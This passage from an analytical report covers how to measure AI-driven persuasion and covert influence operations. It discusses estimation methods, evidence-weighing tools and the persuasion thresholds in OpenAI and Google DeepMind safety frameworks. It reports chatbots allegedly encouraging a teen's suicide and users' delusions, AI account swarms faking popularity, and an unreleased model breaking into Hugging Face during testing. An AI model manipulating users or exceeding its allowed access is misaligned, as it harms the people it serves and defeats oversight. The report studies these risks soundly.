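The estimate is imprecise because so few finds are shared. Four shared operations would give 75, and six would give 50. A larger problem is that the method requires the two investigators to work independently. Suppose the second investigator found three of the five shared operations only through tips from the first. Without tips, the second would have found 12 operations, two of them shared, and the estimate would be 20 × 12 ÷ 2 = 120. The tips halved the estimate because the extra overlap made the investigators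 seem more thorough than they were.

Companies often tip each other off about influence operations. OpenAI's information led Meta to the Burke Institute accounts, and a lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of pro-Russian articles in African news media. Anthropic's Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI, and Google credits Meta with a lead on two Hungarian-language websites. Sharing information this way helps companies catch propagandists, but it makes it harder to estimate how many there are. Companies could fix part of the problem by recording which cases they would have found alone. In at least one case, companies' findings overlapped without a known tip. X appears to have independently suspended some of the accounts behind the false claims about ChatGPT data.

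The estimate is also too low when there are operations that no investigator can detect. If another 100 operations use only privately run models and neither investigator can detect them, the formula still gives 60. Adding a third or fourth investigator can reveal some of the dependence between lists, but not operations that none of them can detect.

The estimate can also be too high, because OpenAI mainly sees operations that use ChatGPT and Anthropic mainly sees those that use Claude. The two companies may find few of the same operations even if each catches nearly all of those on its own service. If only one operation appeared in both companies' reports, the estimate in the example would rise to 300.

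Even matching the lists is difficult. Meta describes a Russian network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 election and also operated on YouTube. In April and May, Google removed several groups of Russia-linked YouTube channels that criticised Armenia's government. Google does not name the campaigns, so readers cannot tell whether any of the channels belonged to the network Meta describes. A similar problem arises in a case that involved stolen data rather than persuasion. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of hacking people through hotel Wi-Fi, and in September Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method. It is hard to say whether to count such a match as one operation or two, or how much the later investigation drew on the earlier one.

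### Outside access to the data

Independent researchers could be the second investigator if they had the data. Companies already share some of it. Meta posts technical traces of removed networks on GitHub, and Anthropic lists websites and accounts. This information helps others find the same operations, but it does not show who saw the posts.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could give researchers more data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers can ask these services for public data. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, they have also been able to apply for internal data. A national regulator checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a systemic risk in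 the EU. It then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance because disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets.

That makes 2026 the first full year in which researchers could use this route. They might request records of how many people saw a removed network's posts, so they could measure exposure directly instead of relying on follower counts. They might also request enough raw data to search for operations the platform missed.

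Platforms have been slow to give researchers even public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

Article 40 also leaves large gaps. Research on the Kenyan or Malaysian operations would qualify only if it concerned a risk in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it, or a service that includes it, so researchers may be unable to obtain the prompts behind an operation. Exposure records also would not show whether anyone changed their mind. To learn that, researchers would need to combine the records with surveys, as Eady and colleagues did.

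### Complaints and lawsuits

Complaints and lawsuits describe cases that takedown reports mostly omit, in which a chatbot is said to have harmed its own user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other suits allege that chatbots reinforced users' delusions. Court filings can include long extracts from conversations, which makes them good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and sometimes of process harm. They cannot show how common such harm is, because most people who are harmed never sue and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely. Incident databases built from press reports have the same weakness. A death after such a conversation also does not establish that the chatbot caused it. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide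 die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be roughly 9,000 such deaths a year among 100 million users even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but that figure counts people in distress, including those whom ChatGPT may have helped. A trial can examine the cause of one death in detail, but many suits settle before a court decides.

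## How to weigh evidence that disagrees

Findings about AI persuasion that seem to conflict can all be true, because they come from measuring different things. For example, a single open conversation with a chatbot moved a hypothetical vote on basic income by 21 points. Eady and colleagues found no sign that Russian accounts changed votes in 2016, and most of the AI propaganda that companies remove had hardly any audience.

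### Whether the sources conflict at all

Suppose a covert group runs a persuasive chatbot in a state with 3 million voters. One voter in a thousand, or 3,000 people, talks to it. It persuades 20 percent of them, or 600, but half change back by election day. The group has moved 300 votes, or 0.01 percent of the total. Accurate reports on this chatbot would still seem to disagree, because a lab study would report an effect of 20 points, a study of the election results would find no effect, and a takedown report would describe an operation with a tiny audience.

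*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) compared three kinds of study that disagreed on how far lower blood pressure protects against heart disease. For the same reduction in pressure, drug trials showed the least protection, studies that followed people for years showed more, and studies of people born with genes for lower blood pressure showed the most. Bias was an unlikely explanation, because the known flaws in the trials and follow-up studies should have exaggerated the protection. The results probably differed because people had lower blood pressure for different lengths of time. The trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the follow-up studies 13.2, while people with the genes had lower blood pressure all their lives, or about 55 years.

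Persuasion studies also cover very different lengths of time. A typical lab conversation lasts about ten minutes, and the hidden campaign by Velez and colleagues lasted eight weeks. Some people will use the same chatbot for years, and neither kind of study can confirm or rule out an effect that takes that long to build up.

Two studies truly conflict only if they measure the same link under similar conditions and get different results. For example, telling a model to argue with plenty of facts worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments but backfired with GPT-5 in the later benchmarking experiments, probably because models respond differently to the instruction.

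### A procedure for weighing

Four steps help to separate real conflicts from apparent ones:

1. State the claim precisely, including who persuades whom, by what means, with what result and how large the effect is.
2. Find the link between message and damage that each source measures.
3. Write down each source's most likely bias and whether it makes the result too large or too small.
4. Combine the results link by link, and give most weight to any result that its own bias cannot explain.

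The table shows the second and third steps applied to the claim that covert AI accounts can shift the vote in a national election by at least one percentage point.

| Evidence | Link it measures | Likely bias | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab conversations | Acceptance | Researchers pay people to attend, and some participants try to please them | Too large |
| Hidden eight-week campaign | Exposure and acceptance | The chatbot had restrained instructions, but few users had firm views on the topic | Could be either |
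| Simulations with language models | None; they calculate an aggregate effect | Agents are agreeable and read everything | Too large |
| Study of Russian accounts in 2016 | Exposure and votes | Committed Trump supporters could not move further towards him, and the study covered one platform | Too small |
| Takedown reports | Production and part of exposure | Companies miss some operations and cut others short | Total audience too small; typical audience could be either |

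No source in the table tests the whole claim. The lab conversations and simulations seem to support it, but their biases would produce large measured effects even if the real ones were small. The 2016 study and the takedown reports seem to count against it, but they are biased toward small effects, and the Russian accounts did not use modern AI. So the claim is neither established nor refuted. A ten-point shift would be easier to assess, because a campaign would have to reach a large share of voters to achieve it, and it would be hard to miss.

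A result is most informative when it goes against the study's likely bias. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of a trial in Belarus that encouraged some of its roughly 17,000 mothers to breastfeed. The encouragement might also have led mothers to feed their children better later on, which would have made breastfeeding look more protective against obesity than it is. The trial found no effect on the children's body mass index at six or eleven, and this bias cannot explain that result.

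The same kind of evidence can be much stronger for a different claim. Greubel and colleagues' lab experiment covers almost the whole chain for the claim that a chatbot can talk its own user into a worse investment, although the losses were tiny.

### How far a null result should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change a belief. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

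*new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the effect exists ÷ chance of the result if it does not)*

Suppose someone thinks an effect is as likely to exist as not, so the odds are 1. A study with 10 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate then finds no significant effect. The chance of this result was 90 percent if the effect is real and 95 percent if it isn't. The new odds are 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so the probability of an effect falls from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

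With 80 percent power, the study would have missed a real effect 20 percent of the time. The new odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls to about 17 percent. Studies with 10 percent power would need 29 independent null results to lower the probability as much.

A study's power depends on the size of the effect, so a null result can be strong evidence against a large effect and almost none against a small one. Velez and colleagues' comparison of hypothetical votes had about 11 percent power to detect a shift of 1 point and 80 percent power to detect one of 3.8 points. If a 1-point shift and no shift were equally likely beforehand, the null result lowers the probability of the shift from 50 to 48 percent. Under the same assumption for a 3.8-point shift, it lowers the probability from 50 to 17 percent.

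Calling a result "not significant" also discards information. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of about 1 point, and such an estimate is roughly a third more likely if the true shift is 1 point than if it is zero. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, the result raises the probability of a 1-point shift from 50 percent to about 57. This is weak evidence for a shift, whereas the word "null" suggests evidence against one.

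Positive results need similar care. A significant finding from a study with 80 percent power raises the probability that the effect is real from 50 percent to 94 percent, provided that the false-positive rate really is 5 percent. That rate accounts only for chance, but participants may also report a shift to please the researcher. If this led half of such studies to find a shift when nobody had changed their mind, the probability would rise only to 62 percent, and recruiting more people would not remove the bias.

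Multiplying the odds from each study works only if the studies' errors are independent. Two significant results with 80 percent power would turn even odds into 256 to 1, but if the same flaw produced both results, the second would add no evidence.

### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Doctors faced a similar problem with tobacco, because nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, discussed how to judge such cases in an address to the Royal Society of Medicine. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal:

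- how strong it is
- whether different researchers find it in different circumstances
- whether it is specific to certain people and diseases
- whether the supposed cause came first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether it is biologically plausible
- whether it fits what is already known
- whether an experiment supports it, such as removing the cause
- whether similar causes have similar effects

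Hill did not require any of his nine viewpoints to be met, and he thought none of them could settle the question of causation alone. The underlying question was whether anything else explained the facts as well as cause and effect did. He also complained that "far too often we deduce 'no difference' from 'no significant difference'". The calculation with 10 percent power shows why that inference is a mistake.

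The claim that talking to a chatbot can change attitudes does well on this list. Researchers have randomised the conversation, measured attitudes before and after, and found effects in several countries and with different models. The evidence on dose is mixed. A conversation persuaded people more than 200 words of text did, but users who more often heard the hidden case for or against basic income were no more persuaded.

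Hill's list helps to interpret an association that somebody has observed. Nobody has yet observed one between AI propaganda and votes, so the list is of little use for judging the claim that AI propaganda has changed an election.

The list is more useful for claims that chatbots harm their own users. Suppose researchers found that heavy users of companion apps had delusions twice as often as other people. Loneliness might cause both the heavy use and the delusions, or people might turn to the apps because they were already becoming ill. If the rate were ten times as high, loneliness would be a much less convincing explanation, because it would have to be extremely common among heavy users and rare among everyone else. Hill made this argument about smokers. Their death rate from lung cancer was nine to ten times that of non-smokers, while their death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most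 double.

The strength of an association is a poor test for harms that affect only a few of the people exposed. Hill pointed out that relatively few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium fall ill with meningitis. A slanted chatbot might likewise seriously harm a few users while leaving nearly all the others unharmed.

### Triangulation

Hill gave a lot of weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. Lawlor and colleagues develop this idea into a method called triangulation, which compares approaches whose main biases are different and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated. It works best if the biases point in opposite directions. If two such approaches give similar results, bias is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to push both to the same wrong answer.

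Repeating a study with the same design can repeat the same bias. Hill borrowed an example in which researchers ask ulcer patients about recent crises at home and use hernia patients for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises, however many hospitals repeat the survey.

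Most lab persuasion studies pay people for their attention, so agreement among them doesn't show whether unpaid people would listen. Simulations with language models add less evidence than they seem to, because the models' training data may include published lab studies.

A better pair would be a hidden-persuasion experiment and a survey that links volunteers' chat records to their opinions. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a determined persuader, because ethics limits what researchers can tell a chatbot to do. The survey would probably overstate it, because people may ask chatbots for arguments that support what they already believe. If both found a shift of about one point on the same issue over the same number of months, neither bias could easily explain it.

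Lawlor and colleagues also describe a check that would suit the survey. Children who had been breastfed were less likely to be obese at seven, but their homes were also less likely to have been invaded by pigeons. Breastfeeding has no effect on pigeons, so differences between families must explain that link and may well explain the link with obesity. A survey of chatbot users could also ask for their opinions on subjects they had never discussed with the chatbot. If heavy users differed from other users as much on those subjects as on the ones they had discussed, the chatbot's arguments would be an unlikely cause of the differences.

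*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance. Persuasion researchers have mostly worked separately, so their studies differ in topic, model, outcome and length, as well as in their biases. Simply pooling the results would make matters worse, because averaging 21 points from the open conversation with 1 point from the hidden campaign gives 11 points, an effect that neither had.

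### Correlation and mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard. As Williamson restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), establishing a cause normally requires evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated after allowing for other factors, and evidence that some mechanism explains how the cause produces the effect.

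Research on mobile phones and cancer shows why the mechanism matters. The largest study found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, as did a Swedish study. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

The reverse is true for AI propaganda and elections, where there are several plausible mechanisms, such as cheap production and persuasive arguments, but no correlation with votes. Williamson lists agent-based models among possible sources of evidence about mechanisms, so simulations could provide some here if their agents responded as people do.

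This standard is most useful for deciding where a lab result applies. Williamson argues that a causal claim can carry over from one population to another if similar mechanisms operate in both and nothing in the second cancels the effect. For example, the chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the result does not carry over to humans.

In the lab, chatbots seem to change attitudes by giving attentive people many relevant claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure is in much the same position, so the lab result probably applies to them. Someone scrolling past an AI-written post is in a different position, because they neither ask questions nor read a long answer. Even where the mechanism is similar, other influences may cancel its effect, since the voter may also hear from family, a newspaper and the other campaign.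 A deflator estimates how much of the effect is lost, and understanding the mechanism helps predict when the loss will be large.

Some philosophers and epidemiologists think that demanding a mechanism is too strict. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "black box" stance, on which epidemiologists can and should infer causes without identifying the mechanism. Hill's case of the nickel refiners in South Wales illustrates this. Among roughly a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years when about one such death was expected, and 11 died of nasal cancer when the expected number was a fraction of one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought anyone would readily call the work a grave industrial hazard.

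Williamson could answer that his thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A pattern as striking as the one at the refinery might be enough. Persuasion research has no such pattern outside the lab, so the mechanism matters more in that field.

### The dispute over alarm

Simon and Altay (2025) make the best-known case against alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that predictions of AI-driven chaos in the 2024 elections failed for reasons that will last. Fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages studied in India contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. On Meta's platforms, AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined during that year's elections.

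Their deeper argument is that false information was already plentiful. People who want it can find it, and those who don't will mostly ignore it, so extra supply changes little. Mass persuasion is also hard whoever attempts it. One American campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and had a minimal effect. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. The removal made no detectable difference to turnout or to how people felt about the candidates.

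Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" of AI on elections but not subtler ones. That conclusion is reasonable for shifts of many percentage points. But the counts of AI content mostly cover material that someone recognised as AI-made, and crude deepfakes are easier to recognise than ordinary text. They also expect that mass manipulation would have shown up as a gap between polls and results. Polls often miss by a few points anyway, so a one-point shift could go unnoticed.

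Some of their evidence is also out of date. They report that only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and that campaigns mostly used it for routine tasks. By the 2026 midterms, chatbot use had grown and campaigns were using AI systems to text voters. These changes make exposure more likely, but they don't show that anyone changed their vote.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are more worried about the future. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. They expect swarms to infiltrate communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. They call these harms conditional because much depends on how platforms recommend and moderate posts.

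Bayes' rule helps explain the danger. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be false as true, and doubles the odds that it is true each time a stranger vouches for it. If ten strangers who reached their views independently vouch for it, the odds become 1,024 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, together they deserve no more weight than one stranger, so the odds should be at most 2 to 1. The swarm is persuasive because it makes one source look like many. Real readers are less trusting, but they would make the same kind of mistake.

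Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, who could not run thousands of identities around the clock or test endless variations of a message, and this is a fair reason not to treat the 2016 result as decisive. But the Russian accounts also struggled to reach people who didn't already agree with them, and AI helps with that only if AI accounts can win real followers before a platform removes them. Most of the Zurich team's accounts lost their audience within two weeks.

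Simon and Altay agree with Schroeder and colleagues that language models can persuade people in experiments, that politicians are a major source of falsehoods, and that researchers should have better access to companies' data. Their main factual disagreement is over whether coordinated accounts can overcome the scarcity of attention and trust that has limited earlier propaganda. They also discuss different periods, since Simon and Altay rely mainly on past elections and Schroeder and colleagues on systems that were still emerging.

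Both sides can cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it finds measurable changes in belief in experiments but little evidence that AI content is manipulating people at scale. "Little evidence" can mean that researchers searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had little ability to detect an effect. For votes, the second is closer to the truth, because most studies have had little power to detect small effects.

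Weak evidence also changes beliefs very little, so people can reason correctly from it and still disagree. After a null result from a study with 10 percent power, someone who thought an effect 10 percent likely should lower that to 9.5 percent, and someone who thought it 90 percent likely should lower that to 89.5 percent.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, they would still disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and so which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Simon and Altay treat small effects as the default and expect those who predict large ones to provide evidence. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run swarm detectors and AI companies to submit models to persuasion tests before anyone has measured the harm. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warn that the lack of a catastrophe in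 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability."

A simple rule shows why the burden can differ from one decision to another. A regulator who wants to minimise expected losses should adopt a measure if:

*probability that the harm is real × damage the measure would then prevent > cost of the measure*

Suppose that requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would cost £1 million and prevent £20 million of damage if the harm is real. The requirement is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. Banning chatbots from discussing candidates might prevent £80 million of damage but cost £60 million, mostly because voters would lose useful information. The ban is worthwhile only if that probability is above 75 percent.

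If the evidence leaves the probability at 17 percent, the regulator should require disclosure and reject the ban. A scientist who reaches the same probability from this evidence should not announce that AI persuasion causes harm. Williamson says that establishing a causal claim requires high confidence that it is true and that further evidence will not overturn it, because other researchers will build on it. He separates this from acting on a claim as a precaution, which may be sensible if acting has few drawbacks or not acting has serious ones.

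Hill reached a similar view without a formula. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fatty and sugary foods they liked. He also insisted that the scientific judgement of the evidence should not be influenced by the decision that depends on it. So a regulator who wants disclosure should say that 17 percent is enough to justify it, not claim that the harm is proven.

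The rule also shows which research would affect a decision. A null result that lowers the probability from 50 percent to 17 percent would change the decision on any measure with a threshold between those figures, while one that lowers it only to 49 percent would change almost no decisions.

### The costs of precaution

One objection to precautions is that they can also do harm, and that their supporters tend to overlook this. Simon and Altay warn that broad rules against AI misinformation could restrict legitimate speech. Constant warnings may also lead voters to doubt honest election results, and attention to AI may draw effort away from older threats such as voter intimidation and restrictive voting laws. Schroeder and colleagues favour intervention but acknowledge some of the same dangers. They note that governments could use badly designed rules against selected platforms, and that requiring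 real identities online would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

These costs can reverse a decision. Suppose a regulator is considering making platforms label accounts that seem to belong to a swarm. It expects the labels to cost £1 million and, if swarms are harmful, to prevent £20 million of damage, so a 5 percent probability of harm would justify them. But platforms also label real activists who happen to post at the same time, which raises the total cost to £5 million, and half the swarms learn to avoid the labels, which halves the damage prevented to £10 million. The probability of harm needed to justify the labels rises from 5 percent to 50 percent.

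Very large imagined losses can also distort the rule, because even a tiny probability that a swarm could end democracy in a country seems to justify almost any precaution. A government with broad powers to decide which accounts are genuine might also damage democracy, so the calculation should include that risk too. Neither probability is known well enough to settle the matter by calculation.

Delay carries risks too. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* quotes the safety report's warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Simon and Altay themselves concede that overreacting to AI may, on average, do less harm than underreacting in the long run. How much evidence a regulator should wait for depends partly on how easily it can reverse the measure. It can drop a disclosure rule that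 turns out to be useless, but repealing a measure that led to a dissident's identity being leaked would not restore the dissident's anonymity.

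## How safety frameworks and EU rules define a persuasion threshold

Anyone who plans to act before the evidence is complete has to decide in advance what would trigger action. AI companies do this in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Companies broadly agree that the danger with biological weapons is a model that helps people with little expertise make them. They agree much less about persuasion. OpenAI set persuasion thresholds in 2023 and dropped them in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added one.

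### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a long conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast, but a model can produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level |
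|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Campaigns, marketers and swindlers would gain a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human; it could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

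OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. In one example, a new model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release until safeguards bring the score to medium, and it protects the model from theft by groups such as foreign propagandists. The company called all its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

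A lab study can test for the low and medium levels by comparing a model's messages with human ones. The high level is much harder to interpret because OpenAI never defined a country-wide change agent. It may have meant someone like the leader of a national movement, but much of such a leader's influence comes from fame, organisation and years of trust, so a chatbot could write better speeches and still lack that influence. The medium level is also very wide. It includes models that out-argue champion debaters, because they are well above "typical" human persuasion but there is no evidence that they can change opinion across a country.

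An AI reaches the critical level only if it persuades nearly everyone to act. In Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment, where only pennies were at stake, the chatbot misled a little under half of those who would otherwise have picked the better fund.

All four levels also leave out exposure. They measure how good the persuasion is, on the assumption that cheap production makes it dangerous. Simon and Altay dispute that assumption, arguing that extra supply changes little.

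### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). One more step would have blocked a release until safeguards lowered the score. That month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the 2023 version and left persuasion out. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

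- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same result with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

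OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through them one by one.

Persuasion meets some of OpenAI's criteria fairly well. A slanted chatbot could plausibly lead people to refuse vaccines, and cheap mass conversation should count as new because OpenAI considers cost and scale when judging novelty. Persuasion does less well on measurability, because most tests measure attitudes, and the petition experiments suggest that attitudes may be a poor guide to action.

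Severity depends on who is doing the persuading. In the invented vaccine campaign from the start of this report, 10 million invitations led to six serious illnesses. At that rate, causing 1,000 illnesses would take about 1.7 billion invitations. The popular chatbot with a slight slant caused 50 serious illnesses among its 5 million users, so it would need 100 million users who consult it about vaccines to cause 1,000. The biggest chatbots have more users than that in total. The harm would also be slow, which gives others time to correct it, if they can detect it at all.

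OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. These measures govern what models and customers may do, but none sets a level of ability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

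Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework split AI safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The case against OpenAI on persuasion is that a company can keep measuring a risk even if it needs society's help to manage it.

OpenAI also had the milder option of making persuasion a "research category", which the 2025 framework created for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. It put nuclear and radiological weapons in this group, even though it said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It left out persuasion, which researchers can study with volunteers recruited online.

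The 2023 category included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Parts of both remain in the 2025 research categories, which cover social engineering by models that act on their own for long periods and deception that undermines a model's safeguards. The framework therefore still includes research on models that deceive their overseers, but not on models that manipulate voters.

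The best defence of the removal is that a threshold is only useful if a company can tell before release whether a model has crossed it. Persuasion harm depends heavily on who receives a message and how, which no test before release can measure. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a single open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. Investigators who watch real accounts can see some of what these tests miss. A model that refused to persuade anyone would also be useless to a speechwriter or a charity.

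That is a good argument against letting a lab score block a release, but a weaker one for leaving persuasion out of the research categories, because monitoring also has gaps. Investigators cannot see operations that run on private models, and a search for hostile accounts won't find a chatbot that misleads its ordinary users.

### Manipulation returns in 2026

OpenAI listed the risk again on 28 May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* rather than its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It names four areas of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

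Its threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses qualifies, and that financial figure is at least a hundred times smaller than the framework's.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of the other areas but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. In the other areas, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. It cannot apply the same caution to manipulation because manipulation has no threshold.

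OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that framework too (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

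Neither reason concerns persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model by the April 2025 version, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

### Google DeepMind's threshold, phrase by phrase

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still marks it as exploratory. A model reaches this level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, but Google gives no numbers for these criteria.

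"Systematically and substantially" presumably means that a model has to produce large changes reliably. Some of the worst cases may meet only one of these conditions. A chatbot that shifts every election by 0.05 points has a systematic effect that could overturn a very close result, but the shift is too small to call substantial. If a chatbot instead feeds one user in a million a ruinous delusion, the effect on that user is substantial but hardly systematic.

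Read literally, Google's phrase "beliefs and behavior" means a model must change both to meet the threshold. In the petition experiments, however, some strategies increased signing without detectably changing attitudes. Google probably did not mean to exempt a model that gets people to act without changing their minds, so "or" would have been clearer.

The framework doesn't list its "identified high stakes contexts." Elections, medical decisions and savings are obvious candidates, and Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their experiments around choices such as investments and food supplements. The list matters because persuasion varies so much by subject that testing a model on investments may not reveal harm it does in custody disputes.

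The phrase "interactions with the model" covers a scammer's chatbot and a companion app, but it does not seem to cover text that a model writes for other people to post, such as DC Weekly's rewritten articles or Radio Lengo Songo's scripts. Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, yet most of the misuse in takedown reports involves text written for others to post.

OpenAI's two frameworks quantify severe harm, but Google's does not. Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation, so no threshold covers a model that could do moderate damage by manipulating people.

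Google's threshold refers to "additional expected harm." "Expected" means that Google does not have to wait for damage. For example, a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion loss is an expected loss of $5 billion, though nobody knows how to estimate that probability. "Additional" means beyond the harm expected in a world without generative AI, a baseline that resembles OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021.

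The choice of baseline can decide whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose swindlers would defraud 700 people without AI, 950 with a rival's model, and 1,000 with a new model. The new model adds 300 victims compared with no AI, but 50 compared with the rival's model. Google uses the no-AI baseline to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, but it may also consider what rival models can do when deciding whether to release it. It could therefore release a model that has reached the threshold because a similar one is already on the market.

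The baseline is also getting harder to observe. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so a new study can't easily find a comparison group whose news, adverts and conversations are free of AI. Researchers will increasingly have to rely on old data or guess what a world without AI would look like.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are lower so that they give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model hits one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case before its general release, which is a reasoned argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

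### Whether society can respond in time

Google and OpenAI both consider how fast the harm would unfold and whether society could limit it. Google expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society could defend against it. It therefore recommends only moderate security against model theft, arguing that stricter measures would hold back innovation too much. OpenAI uses the same consideration as one of its five tests for deciding whether to track a risk.

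Google's use of it makes more sense. Society can respond to a slow harm only if someone notices it, and small effects on votes are very hard to notice. Such a harm could go on for years if nobody measures it.

Google has committed to assessing manipulation before it first releases a new frontier model, and OpenAI has not. The practical difference between the companies is smaller than it looks, because Google has published no numbers and so has a lot of freedom to decide that a model falls below the threshold.

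### Anthropic, xAI and a Chinese framework

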